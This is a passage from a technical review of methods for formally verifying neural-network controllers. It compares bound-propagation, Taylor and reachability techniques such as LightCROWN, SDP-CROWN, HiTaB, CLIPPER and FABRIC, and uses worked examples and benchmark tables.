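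None of these rates is 100 percent, so none of the barriers in the table is fully proved. When LightCROWN reaches its limit on splits, it returns "unsafe" even if it has not found a counterexample, so the result is "unknown" in the terms used earlier. More splitting might settle the remaining cells, but the algorithm halves every variable at once, so each split produces 64 new cells with six states and would produce 4,096 with twelve.

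The results also depend heavily on α, though this has little to do with safety. On the boundary h is zero, so α has no effect on the condition ∇h·f ≥ −αh. But a cell around the boundary also includes states where h is negative, and there a positive α requires h to rise. LightCROWN makes the requirement stricter still by applying the lowest value of h in the cell to the whole cell. With regular training, raising α from 0 to 0.1 cut LightCROWN's rate on the quadrotor from 71.2 to 13.2 percent, the same as both baselines. Hu and colleagues' bound loses less this way because it keeps αh(x) as a function of the state.

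The bound on the dynamics adds slack too. LightCROWN expands the dynamics around the centre of the cell and adds a margin of ½‖w‖²M, where w is the vector of the cell's widths and M bounds the curvature. Every state in the cell is within ½‖w‖ of the centre, so a quarter of this margin would be enough. The formula also counts the widths of all six variables, but only the tilt's width should matter, because for a fixed thrust the only nonlinear terms in the planar quadrotor's equations are the sine and cosine of the tilt. If all six widths are equal, these two excesses together make the margin 24 times larger than necessary. Correcting them would take little work and might help as much as a better bound on the gradient.

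### When lines win and when intervals win

Zhang and colleagues claim that exact slope ranges always give a tighter bound on the gradient than CROWN's. The claim holds for the range of one slope, as the first table shows. It also holds for the whole gradient when compared with the same interval calculation using wider ranges. It does not hold when compared with a method that keeps linear bounds through the calculation, because those bounds let the contributions of different neurons cancel.

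In a small example, again an original calculation, a gradient entry is the slope of one tanh neuron at input x minus the slope of another at x + ½. The verifier has to show that the entry is positive for x between 1 − r and 1 + r. The entry is positive whenever x is above −¼. Using the exact range of each slope means comparing the smallest value of the first with the largest value of the second, which proves the entry positive only for r below 0.25. The parallel lines of Vertovec and colleagues prove it up to about r = 0.6, because both slopes fall as x rises and the subtraction removes much of the shared change.

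Suppose the gradient entry is the slope of a single tanh neuron. Exact ranges prove that the slope is positive on any interval, but the parallel lines cannot prove this when x runs from 0 to 2.

Which effect is larger depends on cell size. Lines should give tighter bounds than intervals once the cells are small enough, because their error shrinks faster as the cells get narrower. In a large cell, where the slope may cover most of its range from 0 to 1, lines can go well outside that range, while intervals cannot.

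Depth makes both weaknesses worse. With one hidden layer, the gradient contains no products of slopes, and intervals lose only the cancellation between neurons. With two hidden layers, the interval calculation passes the uncertainty in one layer's slopes through two weight matrices, taking absolute values at each. For random weights and layers of 64 neurons, the tightness formula from Mao and colleagues implies that the resulting range is about 6 times too wide. Linear bounds can multiply the matrices together before taking absolute values, so in small cells their advantage over intervals should grow with depth. But in large cells, any overshoot in one layer widens the ranges that define the McCormick planes in the next, so intervals may still do better.

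LightCROWN's published tests cover only networks with one hidden layer of 6 to 128 neurons. The method works well on wide layers. On the Dubins car with 128 neurons and α = 0.5, it proved 78 percent of the cells, compared with 53 percent for each baseline. The tests don't include deeper networks, where intervals should loosen the bounds most.

The same experiments also suggest that lines sometimes give tighter bounds. On the Dubins car with regular training and α = 0.1, the CROWN baseline proved 50.5 percent of the cells and LightCROWN only 47.9 percent. If LightCROWN's bound were tighter in every cell, it would prove at least as many cells as CROWN under the same splitting rule. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to LightCROWN's bounds clustering just on the right side of zero, while some of CROWN's lie further from it. But a sound bound that lies further on the right side of zero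 is the tighter one for that cell.

No published experiment compares LightCROWN with the method of Vertovec and colleagues under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues did not test that method, which they say adds parameters and engineering choices. However, Vertovec and colleagues never tuned the weight η between the planes. The two groups used different networks, hardware and cell shapes, and only Vertovec and colleagues checked the condition away from the boundary. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the direct lines from Li and colleagues, which already remove much of the slack in composed bounds.

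The largest systems that each method has handled are:

| Method | Most states in a complete proof | Most states tested with formal bounds | Result on the largest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6, invariance only (4 for convergence) | 6 | Trajectories can't leave one level set |
| Hu and colleagues | 3 | 6 | At most 47.5% of boundary cells |
| Vertovec and colleagues | 4 | 4 | Complete proof |
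| LightCROWN | none in the main results | 6 | At most 92.8% of boundary cells |

The percentages for Hu and colleagues and for LightCROWN come from different networks and grids, so they don't show which method is tighter.

A verifier can compute both lines and intervals in each cell and use whichever bound is tighter, because both are sound. It can also use the exact slope ranges to define the McCormick planes, which would stop the lines from widening the ranges in later layers. Exact ranges take so little computation that this should add almost nothing to the runtime, but none of these papers tests the combination.

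### Can the boundary search miss a cell?

LightCROWN's proof has a gap that tighter bounds don't close. Before it verifies anything, it has to find the grid cells that contain part of the boundary. It evaluates h at the corners of each cell and keeps only the cells where the signs differ. But h can be zero inside a cell even if it has the same sign at every corner, so this test can discard cells that contain part of the boundary.

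The function h(x) = 0.5 − x₁² equals −0.5 at all four corners of the two-dimensional square [−1, 1]², so the search discards that cell. But the boundary h = 0 crosses the cell at x₁ ≈ −0.71 and x₁ ≈ 0.71, and the strip between those lines counts as safe. If the dynamics push the system out of that strip, the verifier will not detect it. A tanh network can produce the same shape with two neurons.

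Zhang and colleagues assume that h is "approximately monotonic" in small enough cells. If h were exactly monotonic in every variable, its highest and lowest values in each cell would be at corners, and the test would be correct. Approximate monotonicity doesn't guarantee this, and the algorithm doesn't check whether h is even approximately monotonic. The assumption is fairly plausible for the pendulum, whose cells span one six-hundredth of each variable's range, but much less so for the quadrotor, whose cells span a sixth.

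As a result, a "safe" answer from LightCROWN proves only that the condition holds in the cells it kept. The paper's theorem requires those cells to cover the whole boundary, and the corner test does not establish that they do, so even a verified rate of 100 percent would not prove safety. The published rates also leave the missed cells out of the total.

The problem may also affect earlier results. Zhang and colleagues say they took the search procedure from Hu and colleagues, who describe it only as a grid search for boxes that contain zeros of h. Both groups' bounds remain sound in every cell they examine.

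A simple repair is to discard a cell only if a certified bound shows that h is positive throughout it or negative throughout it. Vertovec and colleagues apply such a test when they skip regions, and BBV's original design also computes certified bounds on h over each box. LightCROWN could reuse its gradient intervals for this test. If |∂h/∂xᵢ| is at most Gᵢ in a cell with half-widths rᵢ, then h differs from its value at the centre by at most G₁r₁ + … + Gₙrₙ. The cell can't contain a zero of h if |h| at the centre is larger than that sum.

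The quadrotor's grid has only 46,656 cells, so a certified test would add little to a 15-minute run. In higher dimensions, it could be faster than the corner test, which needs 4,096 evaluations per cell for twelve states. Loose bounds would keep some cells that the boundary doesn't cross, which takes extra time but can't make the proof wrong.

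## What do bounds gain by going beyond separate straight lines?

Methods improve on CROWN's separate straight lines in two ways. Some bound several neurons together, which excludes combinations of values that no input can produce. This has helped a lot on image classifiers but very little on a flight controller. Others use the function's curvature, so that slack shrinks faster as cells get narrower. One of these has produced Lyapunov proofs for systems with six and eight state variables, though only in small regions around the target. It is also the only method in this section that bounds the gradient multiplied by the dynamics, while the rest bound the network alone.

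### Bounding neurons together on a ball

CROWN's lines allow every neuron in a layer to be at its worst point at the same time. But if the inputs z₁, …, z_n to a layer of ReLU neurons form a vector of length at most ρ, the possible inputs fill a ball, and one input can reach ρ only if all the others are zero. CROWN uses only each input's range, from −ρ to ρ, so it builds its lines for the box around the ball. The box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

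*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds the linear bounds for the ball itself. It starts from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that can track how pairs of neurons vary together. The time needed to solve such a program grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, so the method reduces it to a formula with one extra parameter λ per layer.

The sum of a layer's outputs shows what λ does. A ReLU's output is z/2 + |z|/2, and for any positive λ,

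|z|/2 ≤ λz²/2 + 1/(8λ),

because the right side minus the left is a perfect square multiplied by λ/2. The squares of all n inputs add up to at most ρ², so

ReLU(z₁) + … + ReLU(z_n) ≤ (z₁ + … + z_n)/2 + λρ²/2 + n/(8λ).

λ sets how much weight the bound gives to the shared limit ρ². The bound is sound for every positive λ, so a program can optimise λ by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does with its slopes. The best value here is √n/(2ρ), which turns the last two terms into ρ√n/2. CROWN's lines have the same slopes but a constant term of ρn/2. With 12 neurons and ρ = 1, the two constants are 1.7 and 6.

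Chiu and colleagues prove that, for a ball centred at zero, their constant is the best possible for the given slopes. It is at most √n times smaller than CROWN's. (Their experiments section has "at least" instead of "at most", which contradicts the theorem.) The whole bound improves by a smaller factor than the constant does. In the example with 12 neurons, the new bound equals the true maximum over the ball, 3.5, while CROWN's lines give 7.7. For balls centred elsewhere and for full networks, they measure the improvement but do not prove it.

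Control verifiers usually start from boxes, and the smallest ball around an n-dimensional cube of half-width r has radius r√n. If each neuron depends on a single variable, this larger radius cancels the whole gain. But neurons usually combine several variables, and then a ball can tighten the bound even when the states fill a box. In the earlier example with a 12-by-12 Hadamard matrix, where the vector of neuron inputs had length at most 12, the ball formula gives the limit of 26.8 that we derived by hand, while CROWN's bound was 78.

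### Splitting activations and adding cuts

β-CROWN splits an unstable ReLU neuron into its two modes and adds the condition for each mode, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, to the bound with a multiplier β, as complete clipping does with its inequalities. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square from −1 to 1, linear bounds gave 3 when the true maximum was 2. Splitting one neuron still gives 3, but splitting both gives four cases with a largest bound of 2.

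Splitting on k unstable neurons produces at most 2ᵏ cases, however many state variables the system has. A controller with 16 ReLU neurons has at most 65,536 cases, which makes this kind of splitting attractive in high dimensions. However, it doesn't directly narrow the range of any state variable, so most of the slack in the bounds on the drone's sines and products remains.

Smooth activations are also a problem, because splitting a tanh neuron narrows its range but never makes it exactly linear. GenBaB, a branch-and-bound verifier for networks with smooth activations, bounds each activation separately, as Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) note in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*.

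A cutting plane is a linear inequality that every real input satisfies but that some of the combinations allowed by the separate lines violate. In the two-neuron example, the outputs h₁ and h₂ always satisfy

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1,

while the separate lines give only h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. Adding this single cut makes the bound exact without any splitting. The hard part is finding useful cuts. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, which both extend β-CROWN, get theirs with the help of a mixed-integer solver.

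Chiu and colleagues compared all these methods, except GenBaB, on image classifiers. The table shows the percentage of 200 test images for which each method proved that no change within a ball around the image could alter a correct answer. The last column is an upper limit on these percentages, found by searching for attacks.

| Network | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit |
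|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, handwritten digits | 1.5 | 36 | 41 | 38 | 32.5 | 54 |
| Medium (CNN-C), colour photographs | 24.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 36 | 42.5 | 47 |
| Large, colour photographs | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

Splitting helps most on the small network, where the verifier can work through a useful share of the cases. Cuts add at most five percentage points to β-CROWN on each of the nine networks compared. SDP-CROWN does far better on the large network, and takes 73 seconds per image instead of nearly five minutes.

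A controller would gain less than the large network did. A colour photograph of this size has 3,072 input values, so the corners of a box enclosing the ball are 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For 12 state variables the factor is 3.5, and for a hidden layer of 64 neurons it is 8. Chiu and colleagues also trained every network to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. Even a crude method that used the ball, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, verified 47.5 percent of the images on the large network in about a second.

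Controllers tend to resemble the small network, on which both splitting and cuts beat SDP-CROWN. A full semidefinite program did better still, at 53 percent, but took about 18 minutes per image. Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN only on image classifiers, and the table's gains from cuts also come only from image classifiers. β-CROWN is already part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier used in many of the control proofs described earlier, but those proofs rely mainly on splitting the state space.

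### Curved constraints on a flight controller

A bound can also use curves where CROWN uses lines. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) encloses the graph of an activation with quadratic inequalities in the neuron's input z and output y. A simple example for tanh is 1 − y² ≥ 0.

They find most of the other inequalities from data. An optimiser fits a quadratic that is positive at sample points on the tanh curve and negative at chosen points off it. They then use sum-of-squares programming to prove the inequality on a thin band that surrounds a polynomial approximation of tanh and contains the true curve. The result is nine inequalities that hold for every z from −20 to 20. One semidefinite program combines the inequalities for all the neurons and returns a bound on the network's output.

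The method was tested on a tanh controller with 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 4 outputs, taken from a study of fixed-wing aircraft. Its bounds were on average 1.2 percent tighter than α-CROWN's. They took 28.5 seconds to compute on a CPU, while α-CROWN took 3.6 seconds on a GPU.

The gain was larger on some random tanh networks. With two hidden layers of 64 neurons, α-CROWN's output intervals were 2 percent wider than the quadratic method's for 10 inputs and 19 percent wider for 40 inputs. But with 10 inputs and six layers of 16 neurons, α-CROWN's intervals were 24.5 percent narrower. The semidefinite programs also slow down as networks grow, taking 378 seconds for the largest network tested, while α-CROWN took 22.

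A tighter but slower bound can more easily reduce total computation in high dimensions, where a small cut in slack means far fewer cells. For the 27-input aircraft controller, a bound that takes eight times the computation per cell would reduce the total if it removed about 14 percent of the slack. The experiment doesn't show whether it did, because the true output range is unknown.

Khalife and colleagues also bounded the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Their output intervals were about a quarter as wide as α-CROWN's. Three simple inequalities already describe each ReLU neuron in these networks exactly, so the improvement comes from bounding neurons together in blocks of ten and from computing better ranges for them. Each bound took 258 seconds, not counting the time to compute the better ranges, and a network needs ten bounds. In the same time, α-CROWN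 could process more than 800 cells, enough to cut each of the five input ranges into thirds. Splitting the inputs might therefore tighten the bounds as much.

### Why cubic slack needs fewer cells

As counted earlier, linear bounds with slack C₂h² need about (C₂/m)^(1/2) cells per side to prove a condition with margin m. If the slack is C₃h³ instead, the proof requires C₃h³ < m, or about (C₃/m)^(1/3) cells per side.

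If both ratios are 100, as in the earlier comparison of intervals and lines, cubic slack reduces the number of cells per side from 10 to 4.6. With six state variables, the total number of cells falls from a million to ten thousand. With twelve, it falls from 10¹² to 10⁸, which cuts the estimated time from two and a half years to about two hours.

Cubic slack is smaller only in cells narrower than C₂/C₃, and it reduces the number of cells only if m is below C₂³/C₃². A verifier can use whichever bound is tighter in each cell, as with lines and intervals.

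Bounds with cubic slack come from Taylor expansions. The verifier computes the function's value, slopes and second derivatives at the centre of each cell, then adds a remainder based on a limit on how fast the second derivatives can change. It computes this limit only once, before any splitting. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, computing all the slopes takes on the order of n times as much work as computing the value, and the second derivatives take n² times as much. At n = 12, moving from quadratic to cubic slack therefore makes each cell take about 12 times as long, but this increase is small compared with the saving if the tighter bounds remove 9,999 of every 10,000 cells.

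The remainder also grows with n, because the corners of a cube with half-width r are √n r from its centre. A cubic remainder is proportional to (√n r)³ and a quadratic one to (√n r)². To keep either below a fixed margin, r has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so this effect alone doesn't change which bound is better.

### Taylor bounds for a quadrotor controller

Entesari and Fazlyab call their version of this idea HiTaB. For a function f on a cube with centre c and half-width r, the bound is

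f(x) ≤ f(c) + r‖∇f(c)‖₁ + ½nλr² + ⅙L(√n r)³.

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives at c, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative, and L limits how fast the matrix changes. Entesari and Fazlyab derive a rule for computing L layer by layer for any network with smooth activations. Their verifier also computes two simpler bounds, one from f(c) alone and one from f(c) together with the slopes, and keeps the smallest of the three.

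Only the last term of the formula shrinks like r³. The formula maximises each term separately, which leaves some slack of order r². For f(x) = −x² with c greater than r, the bound is −c² + 2cr, which is r² above the true maximum even though L is zero. The eigenvalue term can also be up to n times too large. If f curves in only one variable, as ½x₁² does, the curvature contributes ½r², but the formula gives ½nr².

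The test case is a tanh controller with six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs, trained to fly a quadrotor past two spherical obstacles. The quadrotor model has three positions and three velocities. The controller outputs a thrust and the tangents of two angles, which makes the dynamics linear. The verifier bounds the next state in chosen directions over ten time steps, and splits cells until each bound is within a set tolerance of the true maximum. The comparison method uses slopes and a quadratic remainder.

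| Tolerance | Method | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Quadratic remainder | 908,000 | 320 s |
| 0.01 | HiTaB | 119,700 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | Quadratic remainder | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
| 0.001 | HiTaB | 434,800 | 531 s |

At the looser tolerance, HiTaB needs 7.6 times fewer cells and takes about a third of the time. At the tighter tolerance, it needs 3.7 times fewer cells but saves almost no time, because each cell takes 3.6 times as long. If the slack were fully cubic, the reduction in cells should grow as cells shrink. It gets smaller instead, which suggests that leftover slack of order r² makes up most of the slack in small cells.

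These savings may not carry over to a Lyapunov proof. A search for a maximum needs small cells only near that maximum, which is why a tenfold tighter tolerance less than doubled the number of cells for the quadratic remainder. But a Lyapunov proof has to establish a negative bound everywhere in the region. HiTaB also bounds only the controller inside a discrete-time step, not a certificate or its gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab did not compare it with α-CROWN or GenBaB, so the experiment shows that second derivatives improve a Taylor bound, but not that the improved bound is better than linear bound propagation.

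### Third-order bounds on a Lyapunov condition

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* applies Taylor bounds to the continuous-time condition itself, including the product ∇V(x)·f(x). V is a smooth network whose hidden layers can't increase the distance between two inputs, and a chosen constant limits its overall slope. This design gives formulas for limits on V's second and third derivatives. The second-derivative limit grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the third-derivative limit grows with the square of that number.

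For each cell, the verifier expands the gradient of V and the dynamics around the cell's centre, multiplies the two expansions and bounds the remainder. The basic bounds use only the value at the centre and a Lipschitz constant. The table gives the time to verify that V decreases, for a V with one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

| System | States | Basic bounds | Taylor bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.17 s | 0.71 s |
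| Cart-pole | 4 | no answer in 4 hours | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | not reported | 506 s |
| Robot arm with four joints | 8 | no answer in 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

The extra derivatives slow verification with two state variables, but with four they cut a run from more than four hours to 13 seconds. Unlike the continuous-time proofs described earlier, these proofs also allow for a bounded disturbance, such as a light wind on the quadrotor.

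These are the largest continuous-time proofs of their kind described so far, but they cover small regions. The quadrotor's tilt stays within 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, and its angular velocity within 1.4 radians per second. Li and colleagues used a range of angular velocity 63 times as wide in the box for their planar quadrotor. The proofs also exclude a ball around the target, of radius 0.12 for the quadrotor and 0.24 for the arm.

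The algorithm could report success wrongly. It reports success if every cell passes, or if its upper and lower bounds on the smallest margin are within 10⁻⁶ of each other. The second rule can allow a violation of up to 10⁻⁶. For the quadrotor, the required rate of decrease is 10⁻⁶ times the distance from the target, which is less than the tolerance wherever that distance is below 1. A run that ended under the second rule would therefore not prove that V falls. The paper doesn't report which rule ended each run. Removing the second rule would fix the problem.

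The comparison with α,β-CROWN is inconclusive. On the decrease condition, α,β-CROWN finished only for the pendulum, in 4.4 seconds, and stopped with numerical or internal errors on every other system. Those errors are not evidence of how tight its bounds are, and Li and colleagues' extended version did verify a cart-pole. Both verifiers could check that V is positive. For the quadrotor, this took 0.8 seconds with the Taylor bounds and 14 with α,β-CROWN, but the gap was smaller for the arm, at 9 seconds with the Taylor bounds and 11 with α,β-CROWN.

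### What the Taylor bounds still lose

The bound on ∇V(x)·f(x) isn't fully third-order, because the controller is a ReLU network and has no second derivatives at its kinks. The verifier uses only the controller's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the command can change within a cell but not in which direction. The resulting slack shrinks only linearly with h.

An original calculation shows how much that can cost. Let ẋ = 5x + u with the controller u = −6x, so that the closed loop is ẋ = −x, and let V = ½x². On an interval from (1 − ρ)c to (1 + ρ)c, the Taylor bound works out to

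c²(−1 + 10ρ + 11ρ²),

which is negative only for ρ below 1/11. Plain interval arithmetic has exactly the same limit. The physics pushes the state away from the target and the controller pushes it back, but the bound adds the two effects because it doesn't know that they oppose each other. If the verifier used the controller's actual slope of −6, the same expansion would work up to ρ = 0.414. In cells where every ReLU neuron is stable, that slope is available exactly, and elsewhere CROWN's linear bounds on the controller could take its place.

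The bound also loses some cancellation within the physics. Let d be the vector of each variable's distance from the centre of the cell. The product of the two expansions contains a term dᵀMd, where M is the matrix of V's second derivatives times the matrix of the dynamics' slopes. The verifier bounds this term using the absolute value of every entry of M. In the earlier skew-symmetric example, where the couplings cancel, this gives the same bound as averaged McCormick planes, with a limit on ρ of 0.217 for 12 variables.

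Replacing M with the average of M and its transpose would remove this loss. The value of dᵀMd stays the same for every d, but the entries s and −s cancel before the verifier takes absolute values. The limit on ρ then rises to 0.414 for any number of variables. By the earlier estimate, this would reduce the number of cells for the 12-variable example by a factor of about 2,300, with almost no extra computation per cell.

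## What happens to the bounds when the system is followed over many time steps?

Bounds that are exact for a single step can be useless after fifty, because a box can't rotate with the states inside it. This affects reachability analysis, which encloses every state the closed loop can occupy at each step. The method needs no certificate, so it avoids the gradient products that loosen Lyapunov and barrier proofs, but any looseness in one step's bounds carries into the next. Researchers have computed such enclosures for systems with 12 and 72 state variables, but only for a few seconds of motion from small starting sets.

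### Following a set of states

The starting set X₀ contains every state the machine might start in, and the reachable set X_t contains every state it could be in t steps later. Exact reachable sets can rarely be computed, so a verifier computes sets that contain them. In the simplest method, which Li and colleagues describe in their tutorial, the verifier bounds each output of g over the current box, uses those bounds as the sides of the next box, and repeats. If every step is sound, each box contains all the states reachable at that step.

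The verifier usually has to prove a reach-avoid property. For the "avoid" part, it shows that no box overlaps the unsafe states at any step. For the "reach" part, it looks for a step at which the whole box lies inside the goal. If a box overlaps the unsafe states, the verifier returns "unknown", because the overlap may contain no reachable states.

A proof of this kind normally covers only the time steps computed. But if a later box fits entirely inside an earlier one, the system stays within the boxes from the earlier step to the later one from then on, so the guarantee holds indefinitely.

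### The wrapping effect

Suppose a system with two state variables rotates every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, and the starting set is a square of half-width 1. As with the tilted square earlier, each new upright box is √2 times as wide as the last, because the verifier also rotates the previous box's empty corners. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box has half-width 16 and 256 times its original area.

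This is called the wrapping effect. It is a form of dependency loss, because a box doesn't represent how the two coordinates of a tilted square limit each other.

Shorter time steps make the box grow more over the same rotation. A rotation by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees multiplies the box's half-width by cos θ + sin θ. One full turn in eight steps therefore makes the box 16 times as wide, and one full turn in 16 steps makes it 72 times as wide. As the steps get shorter, the factor for a full turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

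Damping doesn't always compensate. The earlier skew-symmetric example pulls every variable towards the target while coupling it to all the others. With λ = s = 1 and a time step of 0.05, each variable keeps 0.95 of its value and adds or subtracts 0.05 of each of the other n − 1. Re-boxing therefore multiplies the half-width by 0.95 + 0.05(n − 1) at every step. The table gives the half-width after 50 steps, for an initial half-width of 1 and signs in S chosen to make its rows perpendicular.

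| State variables | Re-boxed after every step | All 50 steps bounded together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | at most 0.12 |
| 4 | 117 | at most 0.19 |
| 8 | 498,000 | at most 0.36 |
| 12 | 638 million | at most 0.57 |

All four systems are stable, and each box is the smallest one that contains every state reachable in one step from the previous box. All the loss therefore comes from the box shape, so better relaxations can't reduce it.

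Splitting the starting set into cells can tighten the bounds, but it takes many cells because each cell's box still grows by the same factor. In the rotation example, the cells must be a sixteenth as wide as the square for their final boxes to be no wider than the square, which takes 256 cells. If 12 variables rotate in six separate planes, this takes 16¹², or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, cells. Each further turn multiplies the count by 16¹².

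### Bounding several steps as one computation

A verifier can avoid the intermediate boxes by treating several steps as one calculation and carrying linear bounds back to the starting state. In the rotation example, the eight matrices multiply to the identity, so the bound is exact. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) calls this method symbolic reachability and calls re-boxing concrete reachability.

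Re-boxing needs two bounds per state variable at each step, and each bound covers one copy of the controller and the dynamics, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. A joint bound on step t must pass back through t copies. Bounding each of 50 steps jointly therefore takes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 passes through a copy for each quantity bounded, compared with 50 for re-boxing. Disturbances increase the computation further because each step adds unknown inputs that the linear bounds must include.

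Large networks further limit how many time steps can be joined. Akinwande and colleagues report that an earlier group could join at most three for a braking system controlled from camera images.

When the dynamics are nonlinear, joint bounds also keep some of the slack from re-boxing. To bound a sine at step 20 with lines above and below it, the verifier needs a range for the angle at that step, which it gets from a preliminary run with re-boxing. If the boxes are very wide by then, the lines are far apart and the joint bound is loose too. A common compromise is to bound about ten steps together, re-box once and continue.

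### How CLIPPER splits the closed loop

CLIPPER, the tool from *Closing the Loop*, re-boxes by default and bounds steps jointly only where a check fails. It encloses each nonlinear function in the dynamics between two linear functions built from bounds on a grid. If the result is too loose, it can split the range of a state variable at any time step or the input range of a neuron. It uses the gradient of the bound to estimate how much each possible split would tighten the result, and chooses the split with the largest estimate.

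If CLIPPER splits the state at step 15, for example, it computes a new series of boxes from each half and then a new joint bound. Both halves must pass the check. With 96 pieces either way, allowing splits in the middle of the run made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting set, and took 15 to 25 percent longer. Because the two test systems have four and six state variables, this reduction in volume corresponds to sides only about 8 percent shorter.

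CLIPPER never split a neuron on the competition tasks used to test it. In one controller with 500 neurons, only seven were unstable in the first pass. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that most of the looseness in the bounds came from the dynamics, not the network. They also chose their bounds on the dynamics for speed. On the unicycle, a simple car model, bounding each elementary operation separately reduced the volume of the computed set at step 15 by a factor of 3.3 but took seven times as long.

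The 12 test tasks come from ARCH-COMP 2025, a competition for tools that verify control systems. The researchers converted every system to discrete time with simple Euler steps, so the results don't cover the motion between steps. They also ran the competing tools themselves and had to modify the source code of one, CROWN-Reach. CORA encloses states in shapes called zonotopes, immrax uses intervals, and CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the controller with polynomial models of the dynamics. A selection of the results:

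| Task | States | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 10.0 s | no answer |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | no answer | no answer |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s | no answer | no answer |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | no answer | 20.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no answer | no answer | no answer | no answer |
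| Airplane (enclosure only) | 12 | 20 | 14.6 s | no answer | 61.1 s | no answer |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no answer | no answer | no answer | no answer |

Eight of the twelve properties hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them. The remaining four properties are false, so those tasks are useful only for comparing how quickly and tightly each tool encloses the reachable states. In one of them, the airplane task, CLIPPER enclosed two seconds of motion in 14.6 seconds but proved nothing about safety, and immrax's enclosure was tighter.

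In the attitude task, a network with three layers of 64 neurons controls a rotating rigid body through three torques, and the body must avoid an unsafe box for three seconds. CLIPPER proved in 3.5 seconds that it does.

Every tool failed on the quadrotor. Its three positions and three velocities each start between −0.4 and 0.4, and its angles and rotation rates start at zero. Its altitude must come between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. To prove that it does, a tool must narrow its bounds on altitude from a width of 0.8 to at most 0.12 at some step. Wrapping may prevent this narrowing, because it widens the boxes while the controller is bringing the true states together.

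All the tools also failed on the docking task, which has only four states and linear dynamics. Its starting set is 36 units wide in each position, so the number of states is not the only source of difficulty.

### Working backward from the goal

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward run by also working backward. FABRIC follows the starting set forward for most of the steps and the goal or unsafe set backward for the rest, then compares the two sets at the step where the runs meet.

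A proof that the system avoids danger requires a backward set that includes every state that could lead to an unsafe one, so the set may be too large but never too small. A proof that the system reaches the goal requires a backward set that includes only states that are certain to get there, so the set may leave out some of those states.

For the first kind of set, FABRIC uses mixed-integer programming to find the smallest and largest value of each variable among states whose next state lies in the target box. These values form a box that is loose at first because the bounds on the dynamics have to cover the system's whole operating domain. FABRIC then treats this box as the new domain and solves again, until the volume stops shrinking much or it reaches a repetition limit. On a six-state attitude task, this repetition reduced the volume after five backward steps from 25,700 to 125.

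That is still about 290,000 times the volume of the unsafe box. Some of the growth may be real, because a system whose states converge forward in time spreads them out when traced backward. The tests therefore use only two to five backward steps.

For the second kind of set, the most successful method samples points, keeps those that lead into the target, and fits a box inside the region they span. The samples don't prove that every point in the box leads into the target, so a forward bound then checks the whole box. Five steps took about 9 seconds for TORA, a four-state cart with a rotating actuator, and about 5,700 seconds for the attitude system.

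The table gives the times for complete proofs with medium-sized controllers:

| System | States | Steps forward + backward | Forward only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Attitude | 6 | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

A single forward run checks both properties, so it is fair to compare its time with the sum of the two FABRIC times. By that measure, FABRIC is 2.2 times faster on the unicycle and 3.7 times faster with the largest controller. It takes nearly twice as long on the attitude system and more than seven times as long on TORA.

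These gains are relative to OvertPoly, a forward method based on mixed-integer programming. On the competition's version of the unicycle, CLIPPER was about 50 times faster than OvertPoly, so adding backward steps to a forward method like CLIPPER's might not save time.

The published description of the unicycle test is also inconsistent. The backward calculation searches only inside the operating domain, where the speed is between −1 and 1, but the car starts at a speed of 1.5. This could be a misprint. If it isn't, the "avoid" proof also needs a check that the car has slowed down enough to stay inside the domain during the last three steps.

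### Shapes that turn with the states

A zonotope can follow a rotation without any loss. It is the set of all points

c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξ_k g_k, with every ξ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g are called generators. An upright square has two generators, one along each axis. For a linear step, the verifier multiplies the centre and the generators by the step's matrix, so a tilted square is simply a zonotope with two tilted generators. After eight 45-degree rotations, the generators are back where they started.

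Nonlinear steps still add slack. The verifier approximates the dynamics with a linear function and adds a box to cover the error, which creates up to one new generator per variable at each step. With 12 variables and 50 steps, the total could reach 612 generators. Tools limit this number by merging small generators into a box, which brings back some wrapping.

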